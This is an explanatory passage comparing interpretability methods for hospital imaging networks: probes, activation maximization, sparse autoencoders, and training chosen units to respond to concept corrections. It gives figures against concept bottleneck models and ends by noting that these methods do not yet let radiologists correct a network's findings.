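Many hospitals will use networks that were not designed around concepts, so researchers try to find concepts in them after training. Koh and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate the ten knee findings from the internal numbers of an ordinary network. The probes' estimates correlated with the radiologists' labels at 0.72, compared with 0.84 for a bottleneck model. It is also not obvious how to use a probe to change one finding inside the network and see how the grade changes.

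Another method, activation maximization, starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit of the network responds strongly. The resulting pictures can reveal that the network relies on a shortcut. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, the picture for "llama" included the diamond pattern of a wire fence, because many of the training photographs came from zoos. The method was much harder to use on medical images, and attempts to improve it there failed. A strange texture in an artificial scan is harder to interpret than a fence, because it might be a shortcut, a sign of disease or nothing at all.

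Sparse autoencoders are a newer option, mainly for language models. They rewrite a network's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to one concept. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that researchers can then strengthen a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes, which a probe does not allow. If a feature labelled "fluid around the lung" does represent fluid, strengthening it should change the diagnoses that depend on fluid and not the others.

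Espinosa Zarlenga also shows that training can make chosen units represent concepts without a bottleneck. An ordinary network for identifying birds learned to respond to corrections of 22 chosen units, although those units were never trained to predict the concepts. The units still distinguished birds with a concept from those without it fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for models trained on the concepts directly. The method doesn't reduce the labelling needed, because the corrections used during training come from the same concept labels.

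These methods can help a developer search for faults in a network the hospital already has, but they do not yet give a radiologist a dependable way to correct the network when it wrongly identifies a bone spur and get a new answer.
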